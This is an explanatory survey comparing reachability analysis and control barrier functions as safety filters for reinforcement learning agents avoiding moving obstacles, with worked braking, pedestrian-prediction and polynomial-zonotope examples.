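# Safe reinforcement learning around moving obstacles: reachable sets and control barrier functions compared

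## What a safety filter has to guarantee when obstacles move

Safe reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, deals with machines that learn how to act by trial and error and must not do harm while they learn or afterwards. The standard case is collision avoidance, where a car, drone or robot arm has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Many of the things it could hit, such as pedestrians, other cars or a worker's hand, are moving too.

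A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes its current state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less than early ones. To learn which actions earn high rewards, the agent has to try some at random. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that random exploration contradicts any guarantee of safety, which is why engineers still train and test such agents mainly in simulation.

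### Why a penalty for collisions guarantees nothing

Penalising collisions lowers the crash risk an agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Suppose a driving agent gets 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a collision. If it maximises its expected score, it will drive as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers that threshold to about one trip in 10,000.

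Published reward functions have been a good deal worse than this one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked through the rewards in ten papers on learned driving, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. For all nine, Knox and colleagues also computed the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. In no case did driving have to be safer than that of a legally drunk American of 16 or 17 before it came out ahead. (One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

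Designers keep the crash penalty low because an agent that drives badly early in training, and is penalized heavily for each crash, may find that staying still earns more reward and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves. That may well produce a better driver, but training still only makes it perform well on average over the situations it encountered. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in states unlike those it has seen. In their experiments with a pendulum and a simulated drone, ordinary agents kept breaking the safety limits even after training had converged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since those tasks rewarded staying near a balance point and had no separate penalty for leaving the safe region.

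Krasowski's dissertation classifies methods by how strictly they enforce safety. A reward penalty is a soft constraint. Other methods bound the probability of harm, and a third group gives hard guarantees, meaning that no collision occurs as long as the stated assumptions hold. In the dissertation's example, a vehicle's path crosses that of a moving obstacle. The vehicle clips the obstacle under the soft constraint, but with a hard guarantee it slows down, lets the obstacle pass in front and reaches its goal later.

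### The safety filter

Hard guarantees usually come from a safety filter, a separate component between the agent and the machine that checks each action the agent proposes and changes it if it could lead to harm. Some papers call it a shield or a safety layer. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the filter should ideally not change an action that is provably compatible with staying safe. The guarantee depends on the filter, so the agent's decision-making can be opaque.

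Filters differ in how they step in, and Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 published methods into three kinds on that basis:

- **Action masking** restricts the choice beforehand. If the agent picks from a short menu such as "keep lane, move left, move right", the filter strikes out "move left" when there is a car on the left. With continuous actions this is harder, because the set of safe steering and braking commands can have a very awkward shape.
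- **Action replacement** lets the agent choose freely and swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. The substitute may be a random draw from the actions that the filter has verified, or a fixed fail-safe manoeuvre such as full braking. It can lie far from what the agent was trying to do.
- **Action projection** swaps the unsafe action for the nearest safe one. If the agent asks for 2 m/s² of acceleration and the filter can verify nothing above 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5.

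All of them depend on the same check, a function that takes a state and an action and returns "verified safe" or "not verified". The check may reject a harmless action, but it must never pass one that could end in a collision. Engineers call a filter conservative when it rejects many harmless actions, and conservatism is one of the main drawbacks of both methods compared here.

The check also needs a model that covers everything the real machine and its surroundings can do. Without such a model, hard guarantees are not possible.

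### From an obstacle to a set of forbidden states

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, write the model in a form general enough for cars, drones and arms:

x′ = f(x, u, w), with u in U and w in W.

Here x is the state, which for a car is its position, speed and heading, and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The input u is what the agent controls, such as braking and steering. The set U defines the input constraints, which are the limits of the actuators. The disturbance w is anything the model does not predict, such as wind or a slippery patch of road. Its value is unknown in advance, and the guarantee holds only if it stays inside a bounded set W. Engineers can estimate W by comparing the model with recorded motion of the real machine.

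The filter must keep the state x out of an unsafe set, which is a fixed set F for a parked truck. A moving truck has a time-varying unsafe set F(t), which contains the states forbidden at time t.

Computing F(t) starts with the obstacle's occupancy O(t), the region it covers at time t. Most models track the robot as a single point, such as its centre, but the robot's bumper can be inside O(t) even when its centre is outside. The obstacle therefore has to be enlarged by the size of the robot. For example, if a round delivery robot has a radius of 0.4 m and a pedestrian is modelled as a disc of radius 0.3 m, the two touch when their centres are 0.7 m apart, so the robot's centre must stay out of a disc of radius 0.7 m around the pedestrian's centre. For other shapes, the enlargement uses the Minkowski sum A ⊕ B, the set of all points formed by adding a point of A to a point of B. If B is the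 robot's body measured from its centre, the forbidden positions for that centre are O(t) ⊕ (−B), where −B is the body reflected through the centre. B turns with the robot, so for a long vehicle the forbidden positions also depend on the heading.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, also defines forbidden states, using the signed distance to an obstacle. This distance is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its surface and negative inside. A state is forbidden if the distance minus the robot's radius is negative.

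F(t) then consists of every state whose position is forbidden, whatever its speed. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, the 0.7 m disc moves with them, and a position that is free now may be forbidden two seconds later. This assumes that O(t) is known for future t. In practice the filter has to predict it, either as one likely path or as a region that contains every position the pedestrian could reach.

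### Not colliding now, and able to avoid it later

A safety filter must keep the system out of F(t) in the future as well as now. A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b is the hardest braking available. If the car is 24 metres from the wall and cannot steer around it, a crash is already certain, even though the car hasn't touched anything yet. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. A filter that checked only the current distance would have approved every action up to that point. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where no later action helps.

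The filter therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set than the set of all collision-free states. A set S of states is control invariant if, from every state in S, some allowed input keeps the system in S for all future time. With disturbances, this must be possible no matter what values w takes within its bounds. If S also contains no forbidden state, a machine that starts in S can avoid forbidden states forever. In the wall example, the largest such set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b), plus those in which the car is stationary or backing away. Derajić calls it the maximal safe set. From a collision-free state outside this set, no allowed input can guarantee that the system will avoid a collision.

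Krasowski and colleagues use this to prove their guarantee by induction. If the filter approves an action only when every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one approved action, then a machine that starts in a state with an approved action will always have one. Without the second requirement, the proof fails, because an approved action could lead to a state with no approved actions.

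A car that has stopped short of the wall stays safe, but a moving obstacle can still hit a stopped car. Suppose a truck is coming the other way down a single lane at 10 m/s. The car takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, the truck covers another 25 metres in that time, and if the truck keeps going it hits the stopped car. A vehicle driving ahead in the same direction instead reduces the gap the car needs. If that vehicle holds a steady 15 m/s, the car only has to lose 5 m/s to stop closing in, and a gap of 25/16, or about 1.6 metres, is enough. The same speed and gap can therefore be safe or make a collision unavoidable, depending on what the obstacle does next, and the set that the filter must protect changes with time, just as F(t) does.

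### Two tools for a fixed obstacle

The maximal safe set is easy to compute exactly for a car and a wall but very hard for most real machines. Engineers have two main ways to certify that an action is safe without computing this set.

The reachable set R(t) is the set of all states the system can be in at time t, over every allowed starting state, input and disturbance. To check a particular plan, the filter fixes the inputs and lets only the starting state and disturbance vary. The plan passes if R(t) and F have no state in common at any time up to the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the filter computes.

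If the car's full braking is between 7 and 8 m/s², depending on the road surface, then after one second of braking from 20 m/s it has travelled between 16 and 16.5 metres, after two seconds between 24 and 26, and it stops after 25 to 28.6 metres. The filter approves the braking plan if a wall is 30 metres ahead, because the wall is beyond all these intervals. It rejects the plan if the wall is 27 metres ahead, although on a good surface the car would have stopped in time. For nonlinear machines nobody can compute R(t) exactly, so the filter computes an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain the true one. This preserves the guarantee but makes the filter more conservative.

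The other tool is the control barrier function, or CBF. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h that assigns a number to each state, with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly on the set that the machine must not leave. One can read h as a safety margin. It is a CBF if, at every state x in the region of interest,

sup over u in U of h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term h′(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes if the machine is in state x and applies input u. "Sup over u in U" means the best rate any allowed input can achieve (strictly, the least upper bound). The designer chooses the function α, which must be strictly increasing with α(0) = 0; multiplication by a positive constant is a common choice. The right-hand side limits how fast the margin h may fall. It allows a fast decrease when h is large, a slower one as h approaches zero, and none at h = 0.

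For the car and the wall, the plain distance d does not work as h. Its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes at that instant, so if the car reaches d = 0 while still moving, no input satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues make the general point that a geometric constraint alone need not ensure that a safe input exists. The function must also include the braking distance, which gives h = d − v²/16. When the car brakes at b m/s², this h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/8), which is zero at full braking, so the condition always has a solution.

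Suppose the car is 35 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and α(h) = h. The margin is 35 − 25 = 10 metres, so it may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. Coasting would shrink it by 20 metres per second, and meeting the limit requires b ≥ 4 m/s². If the agent proposes to coast, the filter therefore brakes at 4 m/s², the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. This is action projection again. For systems in which the input enters linearly, finding the smallest correction is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very fast.

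Ames and colleagues prove that if h is a CBF and its slope is nonzero on the edge of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the machine inside. Conversely, they prove that if the set is closed and bounded, the slope of h is again nonzero on its edge, and some controller can keep the machine inside, then h is a CBF on that set. So in principle, requiring a CBF rules out none of these sets. The hard part is finding h, because that amounts to finding a control invariant set. The basic form also includes no disturbances, and the quadratic program in their paper assumes unlimited inputs. A designer therefore has to build the limits of real brakes into h, as the term v²/16 does.

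A filter that uses reachable sets computes the possible future states anew for each plan, up to its horizon. A CBF filter checks a condition only at the present instant, because the designer has already accounted for the future when constructing h.

When the obstacle moves, the unsafe set F in the reachability check becomes F(t), and the filter compares each R(t) with the unsafe set for the same moment. A barrier function h made for a stationary wall describes the wrong set as soon as the wall moves, so h must depend on time and its condition gains a term for the motion. Kochdumper and colleagues conclude that a suitable barrier function is often hard to find, "especially in the presence of dynamic obstacles", and that reachable sets handle such obstacles efficiently. They acknowledge that barrier functions can guarantee safety for infinite time in a static environment.

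They were also presenting a reachability-based filter of their own, and three of them co-wrote the 2022 survey, which makes the same criticism of barrier functions. Kim and colleagues instead describe reachability analysis as rigorous but too slow to run in real time on complex machines, and barrier functions as the tractable alternative. Both assessments could be correct. The comparison has to establish which method can handle an F that changes with time, how much computing time it needs, how much needless caution it adds, and what it assumes the obstacle will do.

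## Predicting where a moving obstacle could be

Filters based on reachable sets and filters based on barrier functions both need a prediction of the obstacle's occupancy O(t). Sensors measure the obstacle's current position and speed, but the filters must assume how it will behave after that. If the obstacle leaves the predicted region, the safety proof no longer applies.

Many designers of learned driving systems have left out explicit prediction of other road users. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* lists 29 earlier methods for making such systems safer. Nine of them made no such prediction, and only three used set-based reachability analysis to make one.

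### Four ways to predict

Suppose a pedestrian of radius 0.3 m is walking along the pavement at 1.5 m/s, and the filter has to predict where they could be in two seconds.

| Prediction | Region after 2 s | When the region contains the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Disc of radius 0.3 m, 3 m straight ahead | If speed and direction stay the same |
| Most likely path | Disc of radius 0.3 m, wherever a model expects the pedestrian | If the model's best guess is right |
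| Probabilistic region | Disc of radius 0.3 m plus a margin taken from past prediction errors | With a stated probability, if the pedestrian behaves like those in the recorded data |
| Set-based prediction | Disc of radius 4.3 m around the present position | If the pedestrian never exceeds 2 m/s |

If the pedestrian turns and crosses the road, the constant-velocity prediction is 4.2 m off after two seconds. A learned model may do better on average because it can use cues such as head pose or distance to the kerb, but it still predicts only one future. No finite sample of futures can prove that a plan is safe, because infinitely many are possible, as Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*.

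Simple predictions are still useful for planning. In *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff accept constant velocity for choosing a driving strategy and require the set of all behaviours only for proving a plan safe. In Althoff and Magdici's demonstration, the car likewise plans five seconds ahead using likely behaviour, and the formal prediction covers only the next half second.

### Set-based prediction of a car

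Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed most of the set-based methods for traffic discussed here and released them as a tool called SPOT. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT* page, the tool covers manoeuvres including full acceleration, full braking and arbitrary lane changes, assuming that road users obey traffic rules.

The tool uses several simplified models to over-approximate where a car could go. Each model leaves out some of a real car's limits, so the modelled car can do everything the real one can and more. Wang and Althoff combine three regions.

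**The acceleration-bounded set** treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit *a*. After t seconds, a car that started at position p with velocity v could be anywhere in a disc of radius ½*a*t² centred on p + vt, the point it would reach without accelerating. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses a default limit of 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, which gives a radius of 0.64 m after 0.4 s, 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. The paper's tool also adds the size of the car and the measurement error, and removes positions that a car could reach only by braking to a stop and then reversing.

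A radius of 16 m covers several lanes on either side, and probably part of a field.

**The lane-following set** confines the car to the road and limits how far it can travel. The car may exceed the speed limit by up to 20 per cent but may not reverse. Its engine power is limited, so above 7 m/s its maximum acceleration falls in inverse proportion to its speed, to 2.2 m/s² at 25 m/s. A car starting at 25 m/s covers at most about 54 m in two seconds if the speed limit allows it, whereas the acceleration disc extends to 66 m. The set spans the full width of every lane the car may use.

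Drivers cut corners, so a car could get ahead of the predicted region if the tool measured progress along the centre line. Althoff and Magdici had used the centre line in earlier work and replaced it for this reason. Their method measures along the inner edge of each bend. Where the road starts to curve the other way, the method switches to the opposite edge without counting the distance between them, so no real car can take a shorter path than the one measured.

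**The safe-distance region** is the part of the road that other drivers must leave free for the robot car. Traffic law forbids drivers behind the car from following too closely, and drivers in the next lane from cutting in directly in front of it. The tool subtracts this region from the prediction, except for vehicles already ahead, because the robot car is responsible for keeping its distance from them. Subtracting too much could remove a place where another car may legally be, so the tool computes a region no larger than the one the law protects. Without the subtraction, the prediction would include every car in the next lane cutting in at any moment, which would leave very little room on a busy motorway.

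The prediction for time t is therefore

O(t) = (O_acc(t) ∩ O_lane(t)) \ O_safe(t),

where the backslash means "without". To see that this still contains the true motion, suppose the other car is at a point z at time t. It has respected the acceleration limit, so z is in O_acc. It has respected the limits on speed, engine and lanes, so z is in O_lane. It has kept its distance, so z is not in O_safe. Hence z is in O(t). Koschi and Althoff's proof covers any number of such models, so a designer can add a rule to shrink the set without redoing the rest. Leaving a rule out only makes the set larger, and the filter more cautious.

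The argument so far concerns single instants, but a collision can happen between checks. Two cars crossing a junction at 15 m/s each move 7.5 m in half a second, more than the length of a car, so a filter that checked their positions every half second could miss a collision entirely. The tool therefore computes one region for each interval, such as 0.5 to 1.0 s. For the acceleration-bounded set, it takes the positions the car would pass through at constant velocity and enlarges them by the disc for the end of the interval, when the disc is largest. Long intervals make the region needlessly large, so Althoff and Magdici suggest starting with 0.5 s intervals and halving only those where the region overlaps the space the robot would cover.

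The prediction was tested two seconds ahead on 1,074 vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles highway in 2005, and no vehicle left its predicted region. In a detailed simulation, a vehicle could drive close to the edges of the region, so the region wasn't much larger than necessary. The highway recordings cover only forty-five minutes of ordinary traffic, so they are weak evidence about rare behaviour.

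### Why one worst case is not enough

An approach that takes less computation is to prepare only for the most dangerous thing the other car could do. This works well for a car following another in the same lane, because if it can cope with the hardest possible braking, it can cope with gentler braking too. Wang's earlier control barrier function filter took this approach, assuming that every vehicle ahead would brake as hard as it could.

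Wang and Althoff compare the braking rule with set-based prediction in one highway scene. At 0.4 s, both predictions are adequate. At 1 s, a vehicle ahead has changed lanes. The set-based prediction contains the vehicle's actual position, but the braking rule misses it because that rule assumes every vehicle stays in its own lane. The lane change was legal and left a safe distance, so the safe-distance rule had not removed that position from the set.

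Sideways motion has no single worst manoeuvre, so adding a second worst case for steering would not solve the problem. A car that drifts over gently may end up in the robot's path even when one that steers as sharply as possible would pass clear.

The scene is a good argument for set-based prediction but a weaker one against barrier functions, because the braking rule is an assumption about traffic that Wang added to the barrier function. A barrier function built around the set-based region would also have to account for the lane change. The scene is only one example, so it doesn't show how often the braking rule fails.

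### When a road user breaks an assumption

Assuming that road users obey traffic rules shrinks the predicted set, but people break those rules. The tool therefore compares each road user's measured behaviour with the assumptions in every planning cycle. If a car is driving at 1.5 times the speed limit, the tool raises that car's assumed maximum speed to 1.6 times the limit. If a car reverses, the tool drops the assumption that this car never reverses. Each change applies only to that road user and can only enlarge its predicted set.

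Koschi and Althoff measured how often road users broke the prediction's assumptions in four test drives on a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in March 2019. Motor vehicles exceeded 1.2 times the speed limit in 0.21 per cent of detections and the acceleration limit in 0.03 per cent. Pedestrians broke the assumptions much more often, exceeding the assumed speed of 2 m/s in 5.8 per cent of 15,650 detections and the assumed acceleration of 1 m/s² in 6.9 per cent. For cyclists, the tool had to drop its assumptions about lanes in 31 per cent of detections.

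Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to noisy measurements and incomplete maps, and consider their default limits reasonable because the corrected values were on average only slightly higher. That is fair for cars, but the average corrected speed limit for pedestrians was 3.4 m/s, 70 per cent above the default, although this includes a small margin above the measured speed.

The correction also comes late. When someone who was walking starts to run, the filter has already approved a plan that assumed they would not. The next prediction is right, but by then the robot may be too close to stop. Wang and Althoff accept this limitation and promise only "legal safety", meaning that the robot causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

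### How fast the set grows

If the filter's only information about how a pedestrian of radius 0.3 m will move is a maximum speed of 2 m/s, the region the pedestrian may occupy after t seconds is a disc of radius 0.3 + 2t metres. After half a second the radius is 1.3 m and the area 5.3 m². After two seconds the radius is 4.3 m and the area 58 m², eleven times as large.

Suppose a delivery robot 0.8 m wide is approaching this pedestrian, who is in the middle of a path 8 m wide. The half-second disc leaves 2.7 m free on each side, which is enough for the robot to pass. The two-second disc is 8.6 m across and covers the full width of the path, although the pedestrian's body takes up only 0.6 m. If the robot would draw level with the pedestrian in two seconds, it has no verified way past and can only follow its last verified plan to a stop.

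Designers can shrink the set by limiting acceleration as well as speed. Koschi, Pek and colleagues assume at most 0.6 m/s² in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. The two-second disc then has a radius of only 1.5 m and an area of 7 m², centred on the point the pedestrian would reach at constant velocity. The predictions contained all the recorded positions of 11 walking pedestrians. However, the sample is small, and the sets started out large because the sensor data were uncertain, by up to 1.5 m/s in speed. In later road tests, pedestrians often exceeded 1 m/s², which suggests that 0.6 m/s² is too low for a street. Koschi and Althoff assumed 2 m/s² for a test in a car park. That brings the radius back to 4.3 m, so the set is smaller only because it is restricted to the overlap with the speed-limited disc.

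Traffic rules help where there are pavements and crossings. Koschi, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority. If someone is too close to the kerb to stop in time, the tool drops this rule and predicts that they will step out. With an assumed braking rate of 0.6 m/s², a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s needs 1.9 m to stop. For cars, *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, by Koschi and Althoff, also accounts for road users blocking each other. A moving car can't drive through a stationary one, so it may be unable to reach the space beyond the stationary one.

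Frequent replanning also helps, because it lets the filter work with a shorter horizon, although it doesn't shrink the two-second set. If the robot checks its surroundings often enough, it only has to verify its next small movement and the stop that would follow. Thumm and Althoff do this in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* for a simulated robot arm next to a person at a workbench. They assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and repeat the check every 4 milliseconds. At its top speed the arm needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, during which a hand can travel about 45 cm, so the arm can work fairly close to the person. A car at motorway speed takes seconds to stop, so its horizon has to be at least that long however often it replans.

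Replanning this often requires fast prediction. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of road users and time intervals. Koschi and Althoff's C++ version took 10 milliseconds on average for a two-second horizon in a test car. Prediction took 185 milliseconds in Wang and Althoff's research software.

With all these reductions, the predicted regions left a free path in almost every situation from the 2019 test drives, even in dense traffic. The planner ran afterwards on recorded data because the authorities had not yet approved letting it steer. In one of the exceptions, the map didn't show that the robot car had priority, so the tool's prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn across its lane. The map also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so the tool could use only the acceleration disc to predict where the cyclist might go. Together, the regions for the oncoming car and the cyclist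 blocked the road.

### Obstacles the sensors cannot see

Predictions that start from detected obstacles miss hidden ones, such as a child behind a parked van. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) brought hidden areas into set-based checking. Koschi and Althoff's version covers hidden vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and stationary obstacles. Wherever a lane or footpath crosses the edge of the visible area, the tool places a phantom, an imaginary road user who could be just out of sight. A phantom vehicle can have any speed up to the assumed maximum for its lane, and a phantom pedestrian can also be walking in any direction. The tool then predicts phantoms the same way as real road users and discards those that could not affect the robot car. At a simulated city junction with a sensor range of 33 m, it created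 3 phantom vehicles, 2 phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms.

Phantom obstacles force the robot to slow down near blind spots. Suppose a car passes a parked van, leaving a one-metre gap. A pedestrian stepping out at 2 m/s crosses that gap in half a second. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) or less, even with no reaction time.

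The method assumes that the sensors detect everyone inside the visible area. If the camera software overlooks a cyclist in plain view, the tool creates no phantom there and the guarantee fails. The map also has to include doors and other places where people can appear.

### Regions with a stated probability

Assumed limits on speed and acceleration have to allow for the most agile pedestrian, so they are looser than necessary for everyone else. Several research groups take the limits from data instead. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) sorts recorded pedestrian paths by type of behaviour and computes a separate, smaller reachable set for each type. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates which control inputs an obstacle is using and predicts from those instead of from the worst case. (A zonotope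 is a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of vectors.) These sets are smaller because they assume that obstacles will keep behaving as they have so far.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, attaches a probability to that assumption. It works with any predictor, including a black-box neural network. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to a robot that balances on a ball. The designer collects n recorded obstacle paths that the predictor has not trained on and measures the prediction error on each at a given time ahead, say one second. The designer then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 paths and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. A disc of that radius around the predicted position will contain the obstacle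 with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

If the new path comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. This condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the paths does not affect their joint probability. The proof requires no speed limit, traffic rule or model of the obstacle.

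However, *Safe-Ballbot* notes that this guarantee holds separately for each time step. If a plan has 20 steps, each covered at 95 per cent, the chance of at least one miss could be 100 per cent in the worst case. To cover the whole plan at 95 per cent, the designer can calibrate each step at 99.75 per cent, which requires at least 399 recorded paths and produces larger discs.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all sets of recordings the designer might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee that applies to the one set the designer has. Its formula implies that with 99 paths the true coverage typically varies by about two percentage points, so an unlucky designer may get 91 or 92 per cent without knowing it.

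The coverage of a 95 per cent region is also an average over situations, so if one pedestrian in fifty runs, the region can miss every runner and still achieve 95 per cent coverage. But a miss does not necessarily mean a collision, since the pedestrian may have moved away from the robot.

The harder problem is exchangeability, because people react to robots. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) explicitly assumes that obstacles ignore the robot, and describes this assumption as common in robot planning. Binny and Dixit explain how it fails. A designer records people around a robot, computes the discs and makes the robot keep clear of them. The robot then drives more cautiously, people respond differently, and the recordings no longer match their behaviour. Their method is to record again with the updated robot,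 recompute the discs and repeat until the discs stop changing. They prove that this process converges if people's behaviour changes little enough in response to each change in the discs, a condition that is hard to check on a real street. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods.

A reinforcement learning agent makes this worse, because its behaviour changes throughout training. Discs calibrated around an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one.

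Other recent work tries to make the regions robust to such changes. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adjusts them at every step using the latest sensor data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges them to allow for a difference between the real world and the generative model that supplied the data. These regions still carry a probability of failure. Set-based prediction carries none as long as obstacles stay within its assumed limits, but the Munich test drives show that pedestrians don't always do so.

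## Checking an action with reachable sets

Set-based prediction gives the filter a forbidden region for each short interval of time. The filter then has to find out which actions keep the robot out of those regions. It could test actions one at a time, computing where the proposed action might lead and starting again with a different one if the result overlaps an obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute a single reachable set for all allowed actions and work out from it which ones are safe. Their filter goes through four steps each time the agent proposes an action:

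1. Compute where the robot could be under any allowed input, with one set for each time interval up to the planning horizon.
2. Find the intervals in which this set overlaps the region that an obstacle could occupy during the same interval.
3. Turn each overlap into a condition on the input.
4. If the agent's input breaks any condition, replace it with the nearest input that meets them all.

### Keeping track of which input leads where

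Suppose a car moving at 20 m/s brakes for one second at a constant rate b, anywhere from 0 to 8 m/s². It travels 20 − b/2 metres, so it finishes between 16 and 20 metres ahead. If an obstacle begins at 17 metres, the reachable set overlaps it, but the filter cannot work out from this range alone how hard the car has to brake.

We can keep that information by writing the braking rate as b = 4 + 4α, where α lies between −1 and 1. The car's position is then 18 − 2α. If the road surface can shift the position by up to 0.2 metres either way, it becomes 18 − 2α + 0.2β, where β also lies between −1 and 1. The filter sets α through the braking command but has no control over β, so it must assume the worst value, β = 1. The car stays clear if 18.2 − 2α < 17, which means α > 0.6, or braking harder than 6.4 m/s².

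The expression 18 − 2α + 0.2β describes a one-dimensional zonotope. In more dimensions, the centre is a point and each factor multiplies a vector, called a generator. Zonotopes are popular because working with them takes little computation. As *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains, applying a linear map to a zonotope only requires multiplying its centre and generators by a matrix, and adding two zonotopes only requires listing their generators together.

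A plain zonotope is linear in its factors, though, and most robots are not linear. A car's sideways movement, for example, depends on its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading. One solution is to linearise the model first, as *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) does for a drone. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁²:

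x = c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ

Here c is the centre, each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of the α factors, and gᵢ and hⱼ are the generator vectors. The α factors stand for the inputs, and the β factors stand for everything the filter can't choose, including disturbances and approximation errors. The product terms allow the set to have curves or dents, which a plain zonotope cannot have.

Kochdumper and colleagues preserve the link between inputs and final states by adding the input to the state as a constant that can take any value in the allowed set U. The algorithm then moves this extended state forward in small time steps. At each step, it approximates the robot's equations with a polynomial and adds a set large enough to contain the approximation error. The α factors remain through every step, so fixing their values at the end gives the states that one particular input could lead to.

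### From an overlap to a condition on the action

The filter describes each obstacle's region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each side corresponds to an inequality a·x ≤ b, and a point is inside the region if it satisfies all of them. The robot is therefore outside the region if its position violates at least one. For a rectangular region around a truck, this means the robot is behind the region, ahead of it, to its left or to its right.

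Substituting the polynomial zonotope for x and taking the worst value of every β gives the condition for being clear of one side:

a·c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) a·gᵢ − Σⱼ |a·hⱼ| > b

The sum of absolute values pushes that side of the obstacle outwards by the uncertainty in the robot's position. An action is safe for an interval and obstacle if it meets this condition for at least one side. It is safe over the whole horizon if it does so for every pair of interval and obstacle that overlap.

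The filter then searches for the α closest to the agent's choice that satisfies all the conditions. This is harder than solving a barrier function's quadratic program, because the "at least one side" condition means the filter must also choose on which side to pass each obstacle. It uses an on/off variable for every side and requires exactly one to be on for each pair. The result is a mixed-integer program, a problem that combines continuous and on/off variables.

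### A worked example

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial system that has two states and two inputs:

x₁′ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w

x₂′ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

The system starts at (0, 0), and the horizon is one second. The input u₁ can be anywhere from −1 to 0 and u₂ from 0 to 2, while the disturbance w stays within ±0.01. In terms of factors, u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. After one second, the reachable set is

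x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

The unsafe set contains the states where 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. Suppose the agent proposes the factors (0.3, 0), which stand for the inputs (−0.35, 1). If we ignore the uncertainty, the system would end up at about (3.52, 1.35), inside the unsafe set.

To be clear of the second edge, x₁ + 4x₂ must stay below 8 even in the worst case, β = 1. Substituting the two expressions gives

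2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

For the proposed action, the left side is 0.72, so the filter has to correct the action. The nearest action that satisfies the condition is about (0.01, 0.19), which corresponds to inputs of −0.49 and 1.19. Clearing the first edge instead would require a correction more than twice as large. Kochdumper and colleagues give the solution as (0.04, 0.2). With their rounded coefficients, this makes the left side −0.24, which slightly exceeds the limit of −0.3, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the method.

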